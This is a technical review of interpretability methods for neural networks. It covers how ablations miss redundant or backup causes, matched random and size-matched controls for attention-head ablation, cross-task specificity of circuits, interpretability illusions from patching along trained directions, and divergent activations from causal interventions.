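*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the difficulty to the definition of a cause behind these experiments, which is something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By this definition, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, as happens with backup heads, which take over when another head is ablated.

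In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons feed a third, whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron outputs $\sigma(5(a_1 + a_2) - 2.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which flattens near 0 and 1. With both inputs at 1, the output is 0.999. Removing either input lowers it only to 0.92, but removing both lowers it to 0.08. A search that drops components with effects below 0.1 would discard both inputs.

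Mueller adds that in preemption, a simple ablation finds the first cause and misses the backup. This is true only when the backup compensates partially. If it compensated fully, ablating the first cause would not change the output, and the method would miss both causes.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each can be measured. Mueller shows that single ablations can miss causes, but does not estimate how many they miss.

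Mueller's second point is that causal dependence is not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have survived anyway.

One of the toy models that McGrath and colleagues use to explain late MLP layers has the same structure. An early component writes $x$ and a later one reads it and writes $-x$, so the output is 0. Ablating only the later component changes the output to $x$. Ablating only the early one leaves the output at 0, because the later one then has nothing to cancel. The early component does have no net effect on the output, but anyone who dropped it from the explanation could not say what the later component is for.

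Mueller tried this on a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the final answer, and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. The search also found features for citations, which probably reflect the texts used and have little to do with counting. This example shows that a search aimed at the final output can omit steps that matter. It is weaker evidence of a broken chain, because the omitted features' effects on the output might have been too small to pass the cutoff.

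An ablation can also seem harmless when nothing is redundant in these senses and no component responds to another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs a case in which the sign of a score decides the answer. The score is a constant 0.5 plus the outputs of three components, each $-0.5$, for a total of $-1$. Deleting one component raises the score to $-0.5$ and leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing its output instead with $+1$, its value on a second input, raises the score to $+0.5$ and flips the answer.

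Patching any one component therefore changes the answer, but ablating any one does not. Someone who recorded only the answers would conclude from the ablations that each component is dispensable and from the patches that each is decisive. The logit difference is more informative, because ablating any one component halves it. This is a good reason to measure it even when the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

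### Finding what a single ablation hides

Joint ablation is the obvious remedy, and it solves the OR case completely, but there are many combinations to test. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the ablated set, choosing whichever does the most damage. In the OR network, though, this search has no basis for choosing its first component, because removing any single component has no effect. Mueller therefore also recommends activating components in runs where they are normally inactive, in line with Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions.

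Researchers can also freeze later components at the values they had before the ablation. Suppose $y = a + b$, where $a$ is 1 and the backup $b$ computes $1 - a$. Ablating $a$ makes $b$ rise to 1, so $y$ doesn't change. With $b$ frozen at 0, ablating $a$ lowers $y$ to 0. Freezing exposes a backup that responds to the ablation, but not one that was already active, such as $b$ in the OR network, which is 1 before the ablation.

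Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm during an ablation and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's norm most. Freezing all the later layers too, however, would make early layers look useless. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through the layers after them. Results with and without freezing are therefore most useful when reported together.

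Another option is to remove the components already found and search again. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for circuits that distinguish people from things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing. They searched GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and kept the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. A faithfulness of 100 per cent means that the model prefers person nouns as strongly as on the "inspected" prompt, and 0 means that it behaves as on the "flooded" prompt.

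After they removed the whole circuit, the best replacement the search found had a faithfulness below 0.05 per cent in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement reached 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup circuit, at least none that their method can find.

The second search adds less than it seems to, because Punzo and colleagues had already ablated the same 20 connections in the full model. Everything else was free to respond, yet faithfulness fell to between 1.4 and 5.6 per cent. A working backup would have kept it higher. A new circuit built from the remaining connections could do much better than all of them together only if some of the connections it left out were pushing the model away from the right answer. Searching again is more useful when the first ablation leaves the behaviour largely intact,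 because something else must then be producing it.

The location of the ablation may also explain the result. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important in these circuits. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so overwriting that connection with its value from the "flooded" prompt gives much of the network the wrong verb. A later backup that gets the verb by the same route would fail too. The name movers come near the end of their circuit, and ablating them leaves intact the information that the backup heads use.

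Punzo and colleagues accept that their search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that only another dataset or measure would reveal. Other recent evidence suggests that backups remain a practical problem. Khemais cites work by Gong and colleagues, who found across nine models that ablations activate dormant backup components, which distorts estimates of each component's importance.

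## Zeroing attention heads with and without matched controls

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a component performs the task because ablating it does great damage. The ablation might instead have removed something that every task needs, or the model might be fragile to any disturbance at that point. To rule out these explanations, researchers need a matched control, which usually means applying the same intervention to comparable components chosen at random.

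In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined several of these problems in GPT-2 small. The paper is a single-author preprint about a small model, but its checks are simple enough for others to repeat.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang was auditing existing code for ablating attention heads and found that it didn't ablate single heads at all.

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. If $h_i$ is the vector from head $i$ and $W_i$ is the part of the matrix that acts on it, the layer adds

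$$W_1h_1 + W_2h_2 + \dots + W_{12}h_{12}$$

To ablate head 3, a researcher has to zero $h_3$ before the multiplication, which deletes one term from the sum. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers that come out of the multiplication. The matrix mixes the heads, so each number in the output can contain contributions from all 12. The mistake is easy to make because the output is as long as the input and looks as if it divides among the heads in the same way.

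Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, 3 and 1, and an output matrix converts these to their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head properly gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first output number instead gives (0, 2). This intervention is weak because it leaves part of the first head's contribution in place, and lossy because it also removes part of the second head's.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The prompt lists four words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared none. Two random sets of five heads would also share none about 84 per cent of the time, so the faulty ranking was roughly as useful as a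 random one. In DistilGPT2, a six-layer model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again shared no heads.

### Scores that can't fall any further

Huang also tested the heads on addition problems, to see whether they mattered only for copying. GPT-2 small got none of these problems right even before any ablation, so accuracy could not fall any further, even if ablation did damage (a floor effect).

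A floor effect can make an attention head look specialised when it isn't. Suppose ablating a head cuts copying accuracy from 99.5 to 60 per cent and leaves addition accuracy at 0. A researcher might report that the head matters for copying and not for addition, but addition accuracy was already 0, so the ablation couldn't have lowered it.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of an ablation's effect when it starts near its maximum. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing which word ranks first. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports a similar problem on the name-completion task in OLMoE 1B-7B, a larger open model. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to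 0.95.

Huang therefore used log-probability, which can still fall on both tasks. The right answer's log-probability averaged −7.44 on addition, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and −0.83 on copying, or about 44 per cent.

### A test against 1,000 random draws

With the corrected method, Huang used 100 copying prompts to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage, then measured the damage on 100 new prompts. The new prompts matter because the top five of 144 heads usually rank that high partly by chance. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect in this case.

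On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with two controls, each made of 1,000 random draws of five heads. The average effect was 0.029 when the heads came from anywhere in the model and 0.051 when they came from the same layers as the selected heads. No draw in either control had an effect as large as that of the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

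So the selected heads stand out, and the layers they are in don't explain the result. The evidence that they are specific to copying is weaker. Zeroing the same heads also hurt performance on addition, and the effect on copying was only 0.139 larger. Random sets of heads produced a gap at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result, and the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

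About two thirds of the original damage therefore appeared on a task unrelated to copying. DistilGPT2 gave a different result, with a gap of 0.492 (p = 0.001), so it may have heads that matter mainly for copying. For GPT-2 small, Huang claims only that removing these heads does more damage than removing others, not that they carry out the copying. Huang also used only zero ablation, which may account for some of the damage.

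### When random heads do nearly as much damage

Huang's controls average the effects of heads removed one at a time. When Xu removed several heads together, the same-layer control was sometimes too blunt to be useful.

Xu studied four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. For each task, Xu picked heads whose attention pattern seemed suited to it, mean-ablated them as a group, and compared the result with ten random groups of the same size from the same layers. One task was to continue a sequence such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, the five selected heads were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. Ablating random groups of five from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The 80.5-point drop is therefore much weaker evidence that the selected heads continue the sequence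 than it would appear without the control.

Xu first zeroed a single random group of heads as a control, which lowered performance by 40.7 points. Against that control, zeroing the selected heads appeared twice as damaging. With ten random groups, the ratio fell to 1.4.

A floor effect also limits this comparison. Removing the selected heads took OLMo 1B's accuracy from 80.5 per cent to zero. Accuracy couldn't fall any further, so 1.4 was the highest ratio possible given the drop in the control. The selected heads may be far more important than their neighbours, but accuracy can't measure that difference when the control ablation already causes most of the possible drop.

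Xu argues that removing any five first-layer heads is destructive because they process the input for everything that follows. This is plausible for OLMo 1B but doesn't explain every case. On the same task in Pythia 1B, removing the five selected heads, only one of which was in the first two layers, lowered the score by 38 points. Removing random groups lowered it by 21.0 points on average, but the results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so at least one random group did much more damage than the selected one.

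First-layer controls can sometimes distinguish the effect of zeroing particular heads from that of zeroing random ones. In a companion preprint, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Zeroing four first-layer heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while zeroing four random heads in the same layer had no effect. The control has to be run on each model because its usefulness can't be predicted from the layer.

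The comparison was also very clear on one of the four tasks in Pythia 1B, completing a date range with a year later than the starting one. Ablating the five selected heads lowered performance by 69 points, and ablating any of the random groups had no effect. This is good evidence that these particular heads matter, but it doesn't show what they compute.

A ratio can exaggerate a result when the control's average is close to zero. Xu reports that zeroing five heads that attend to the right name in OLMoE 1B-7B had 34 times the effect of the control, with a loss of 18 points against an average of 0.5 for random groups of heads. The random groups had a standard deviation of 5.1, so a slightly different set of draws could have changed the ratio greatly. A more informative comparison is that the selected heads' loss was about 3.4 standard deviations above the control's average.

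### Disturbances of the same size

Ablating random heads shows whether damaging other components would have done as much harm, but not whether a different disturbance to the same component would have. In the preprint *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested the latter in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, another way of passing information along a sequence. They mean-ablated one attention or Mamba block at a time.

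If a block outputs $x$ and its average output is $\bar{x}$, mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order, using ten different shuffles for each block. If $\Delta$ is (3, 0, −1), the control might add (0, −1, 3), which has the same length and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Because the length and place match, any extra damage from the real ablation must depend on what it removed.

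In the smallest model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block did. The shuffled versions lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the drop is not evidence that the block's own computation mattered. Across all 12 blocks, the average difference between the real and shuffled drops was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to 0.016.

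The test can detect a difference when there is one. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only image classifier, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating a single block does less damage there, 0.34 points on average in the smallest model compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also compared these differences with the damage itself. On a scale where 0 means that shuffling reproduces all the damage and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage, the smallest MambaVision scored 0.20 and DeiT-Small 0.91. Swin-T, another attention-only model, scored 0.24, so MambaVision isn't as unusual as the raw differences suggest.

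Shuffling can itself be lossy. It may put a large value into a position that normally holds a small one, and in the first layer of DeiT-Small it caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. To check for this, Kousar and Zia tried a second control that keeps every value in place but randomly flips signs. In the attention block that had seemed most important, flipping signs caused a 1.35-point drop, close to the result from shuffling. They also found that one shuffle isn't enough. In the first block of Swin-T, the real ablation did 1.65 points more damage than a single shuffle, but only 0.32 points more than the average of ten shuffles.

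The six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision clearly carry information the model needs, but ablating them one at a time hides most of it. Ablating all six together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. Shuffling all six in a way that kept their disturbances aligned with one another caused a loss of only 7.8 points.

### Damage to other tasks

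Even when ablating a set of components does more damage than ablating any of the random controls, those components may matter for every task. The preprint *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring the damage to others. It used six tasks, including two-digit addition, name completion and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

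They scored every component on each of 1,000 prompts with a fast, gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching it. A task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top tenth on at least half of those prompts. They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 other prompts.

Let $d_{A,B}$ be the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for $A$ is

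$$d_{A,A} - \text{average of } d_{A,B} \text{ over the other five tasks}$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 58 on average, the 2-point difference is very little evidence that the circuit is specific to addition.

Li and Subramani computed this for circuits made of heads and MLP layers and for circuits made of single neurons, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up.

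| Circuit | Damage beyond the random set, as a share of normal accuracy | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

In the first row, ablating a task's circuit did far more damage than ablating the random sets, but ablating another task's circuit was almost as harmful. Many researchers would take the comparison with random sets as proof that they had found the mechanism for each task, which is the plainest form of the overclaim. Circuits for different tasks also shared many components, with an average overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Circuits for the *same* task found by the two scoring methods overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice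 of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

There are two reasons to be careful with that row. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the top tenth of components includes all 28 of the model's MLP layers. This leaves none outside the circuit for a random set with the same make-up, so the 56 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. A model without its MLP layers is also unlikely to do any task well. If ablating any of the six circuits pushes accuracy close to zero, the gap will be close to zero too, even if the circuits contain some specialised parts.

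In another test, which avoids part of this problem, they ablated only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent on average. So some specialised components seem to exist, but most circuits at this level don't isolate them.

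Circuits made of neurons were much more specific but less consistent. Only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt belonged to the circuit for the task, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and MLP layers. On name completion, ablating the shared neurons didn't reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason by removing features that a separate tool had extracted from Gemma-2-2B's activations. Removing the 256 features shared across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The shared features probably encode the sentence template, and those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

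### How far zero and mean ablation agree

Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two ablation methods correlated at 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one scoring method and 0.80 with the other. This is reassuring, but they removed large groups of components and measured accuracy, and the results for finer questions can depend much more on the replacement value.

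In a small, unreviewed experiment posted on a forum in May 2026, one person looked for the attention head that drives a single feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, far more than zeroing the head most important for the copying task, so head 3 looked like the driver. Mean ablation of head 3 instead raised the activity by 7 per cent. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14 per cent increase, from head 2, and no head looked like a driver.

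The experiment covered one model and one layer, with artificial prompts and no resample ablation, and its author warned against relying on the exact sizes of the effects. The author took the result as a reason to distrust zero ablation, but mean ablation may have preserved the signal that head 3 sends, because the averages came from the test prompts, which all contained a repetition. Averaging over prompts without a repetition, as Wang and colleagues did for the name-completion circuit, would make the test of head 3 much more informative.

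## Patching a direction that the model does not normally use

Overwriting the output of a whole head or layer makes it hard to study one piece of information, because the same activation carries many others. Researchers can make a narrower change by overwriting the activation only along a single direction. This can change the model's answer exactly as they expected, but through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

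### How two inert directions combine

Let $v$ be a vector of length one. The projection $p = v \cdot a$ is a single number that measures how far an activation $a$ extends along $v$. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along $v$, a researcher computes

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ keeps its value from prompt B. The patch can have the intended effect only if the projection onto $v$ differs between the two prompts and the output depends on that projection. A direction that the model uses to carry the information meets both conditions, but so can a direction that combines two unrelated parts, one along which the activations differ between the prompts and another that affects the output.

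Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network's output is $y = s + 2h_2$, where $s$ is a signal that bypasses the component through the residual stream. On prompt A, $s = 1$ and the activation is $(1, 0)$, so the output is $1$. On prompt B, $s = -1$ and the activation is $(-1, 0)$, so the output is $-1$. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_1$ causally disconnected because it distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. They call a direction like $h_2$ dormant because changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts.

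We can also patch along the diagonal, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$. The projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ for prompt A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for prompt B, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to prompt B's activation, which gives $(0, 1)$. The output becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, the same as on prompt A.

| What the patch copies from prompt A into prompt B | Resulting activation | Output |
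|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| $h_2$ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The projection on the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the component's whole activation leaves the answer unchanged, but copying only the part along the diagonal reverses the answer. The network's signal bypasses the component, so a researcher who patched only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the component carries the signal.

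An even mix of the two parts gives the largest effect. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the first axis, the patch changes $h_2$ by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha = \sin 2\alpha$, which is greatest at 45 degrees. At 10 degrees the change is only 0.34 and the output stays negative. A search for the direction with the strongest effect would therefore tend to find the diagonal.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

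Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name-completion circuit. The S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) signal to the name movers (layers 9 to 11) whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but is not part of the published circuit.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output. They trained one direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word of the prompt. Then they patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, with names and a sentence template not used in training.

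The hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions, and an output matrix maps it to the residual stream, which has 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. These make up the matrix's nullspace, the set of vectors that it maps to zero. The trained direction can therefore be split into a part in the nullspace, which provably does nothing on its own, and a remainder.

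For the residual stream, they used the nullspace of the matrices that the name movers use to read it. This test is only approximate, since other components read the stream too.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP layer's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
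| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction lost much less of its effect, so the researchers regard it as faithful to the model's computation. Patching this direction still had a somewhat larger effect than patching the whole activation, so such a difference is a warning sign but doesn't prove an illusion.

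They confirmed the residual-stream direction in other ways. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values along it for the two name orders. They also found a second direction without training on the output, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along this second direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5 per cent.

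The strongest evidence against the MLP direction comes from a test on an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its output was the same size as the real layer's. The researchers trained a direction in the random layer's hidden activation, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that layer's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the real layer did. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on the layer's position in the network.

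### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer at the subject's last token so that patching along it would change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" should change "Paris" to "Rome". The trained directions changed answers, but they lost this effect without their nullspace parts. Patching the layer's whole hidden activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference.

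They fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts, which makes a spurious solution easy to find. They suggest that the effect is strongest when researchers overfit to a small dataset. The experiment shows that such directions exist for facts, but not how often they would mislead a study that trained one direction on many examples.

The experiment is also relevant to fact editing. Let $u$ be the hidden activation for the Eiffel Tower prompt and $W$ the layer's output matrix. The patch adds the vector $d = (p_{\text{Colosseum}} - p_{\text{Eiffel}})\,Wv$ to the layer's output. Changing the matrix to $W + d\,b^{\top}$, with $b$ chosen so that $b^{\top}u = 1$, adds the same vector and is a rank-one edit, the kind that ROME makes. The edit applies at every token instead of one, but it changed the model's answers almost exactly as the patch did.

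An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by connecting a direction that varies with the subject to one that can change the answer. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had found little effect. Rank-one edits can work this way, but that doesn't show that most of ROME's edits do.

### Checks on a patched direction

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common, although their argument is informal. When one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, an MLP layer between them also receives it, so the layer's hidden activation usually varies with the signal. The layer's output matrix can usually also write along the direction that the later component reads, even if the layer never does so in normal use. The illusion arises from these two properties together, and circuits often have unused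 MLP layers between their components.

They recommend searching for directions at a bottleneck such as the residual stream. All the information from earlier layers passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch as $s$ does in the example above. At other locations, a researcher can remove the nullspace part of the direction and patch again, or compare the result with a patch of the whole activation. Neither comparison needs new training. The researcher can then check which components write along the direction on ordinary prompts and whether it has the same role in ordinary text, since a high score on the patching task doesn't establish either.

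### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the label "illusion". They accept that directions with these properties are common but regard them as discoveries about how the network represents information. Several of these researchers developed DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the later conference version of the paper they criticise.

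They work through a toy network from the original paper, with one sign changed. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The second neuron is always 0, so the third carries the signal. Patching the third neuron from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two neurons gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5.

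Wu and colleagues then apply the nullspace test to the third neuron. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part that can't affect the output is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching along only the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The one neuron that everyone agrees on would therefore count as an illusion under this test.

The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, but the remainder's length is only about 0.45. Stretching the remainder to length one restores the full output of 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote to the reply. But stretching the diagonal direction's remainder also gives 5, because both remainders lie along the only direction in this network that affects the output. Without stretching, the diagonal direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the real one.

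The test therefore can't distinguish the true direction from the false one in this network, whichever scaling a researcher uses. This failure supports the reply's argument that the test doesn't define a faithful direction. It is a weaker objection to the GPT-2 results, because an MLP layer in GPT-2 has hundreds of directions that affect the output, and two remainders needn't coincide.

Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the MLP direction reversed at most 4.2 per cent of answers. They treat this as a failure to find any structure, and mention that their own study of the chat model Alpaca reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues' answer to this kind of concern is that four heads write the position signal and three others mainly read it, so patching one component at one token will rarely reverse an answer. The objection also has little force for the experiments on factual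 recall, where patching did change the answers.

The two groups disagree mainly about what a successful patch is evidence of. Wu and colleagues take it as evidence of causal structure in the network, whether or not ordinary inputs use that structure. Makelov and colleagues want to find the variables that the model actually uses. The evidence from name completion favours Makelov and colleagues on the question of actual use, because the MLP layer's output hardly varies with name order until someone patches it, and the patch works just as well on a layer with random weights.

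Researchers could test this more directly. If the effective part of the direction sometimes varies on ordinary prompts, they could check whether the model's answer varies with it. They could also hold the signal in the residual stream fixed while giving the MLP layer its input from a prompt with the other name order. If this doesn't change the answer, the layer doesn't normally carry the information.

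### Activations that no input produces

Even the correct patch in the toy network produces an activation, $(1, 0, 5)$, that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025; ICLR 2026 oral) examines how often interventions produce such activations and when this matters.

They begin with a proof for the simplest case. Suppose a class of inputs produces activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take the source $c + (r, 0)$ and the target $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge. Keeping the source's first coordinate and the target's second gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

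$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

The patched activation is about 41 per cent too far out, although each of its coordinates is normal. The result extends to any number of dimensions. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every activation patched this way.

The proof guarantees that some pairs of activations produce a bad patch, but not that most do. If both activations are drawn uniformly at random from a disc, only about 9 per cent of patches fall outside it. The proof also treats the activations as filling a solid region with a sharp edge, which real activations may not do.

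They then measured divergence in three common methods, all in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They used it to change which attribute the model links to which entity.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. The rebuilt activation then replaces the original.
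- Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search, learns which directions to patch and how many.

Grant and colleagues mainly measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. The measure counts every dimension, including those with no effect on the output, so it can't show whether the divergence matters. They therefore say that the divergence doesn't invalidate the methods or their published results. They also mention more drastic interventions, in which researchers multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

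### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. The slides from Grant and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Adding $(1, 1)$ to the input of the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ doesn't change its output, because $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 2 = 0$. A patch that moves an activation in this direction therefore can't affect a claim about the matrix's output. It can still invalidate a claim about a single weight, because it changes the product of each weight and its input while leaving the sums of those products the same.

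A patch can also be harmless outside the nullspace. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value $b$, and $b$ is normally large whenever another value $a$ is large. Patching $b = 1$ into an activation with $a = 5$ and $b = 5$ creates the pair $(5, 1)$, which the model does not normally produce. But $b$ is still positive, so the network behaves as before.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They build a small network with four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three units that each output 0 if their sum is negative:

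$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network chooses class A if any unit is active. The class A activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which turns on $u_1$, and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which turns on $u_2$. The class B activations are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, which turn on no units. No natural activation turns on $u_3$.

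The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now chooses class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because $u_3$, a unit that class A inputs never use, has a value of 0.5. For the other class B activation, the patch works through $u_1$, which class A inputs do use. A researcher who checked only the network's choice could not tell the two cases apart.

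As a safeguard, they suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point among mixtures of natural class A activations. In this example that point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two real class A activations. It activates no unit, so the switch to class A disappears for both class B inputs, including the one whose switch had gone through $u_1$. A network can respond to an average of natural activations differently than to any of the activations themselves, so the disappearance is weak evidence about the route the original patch took.

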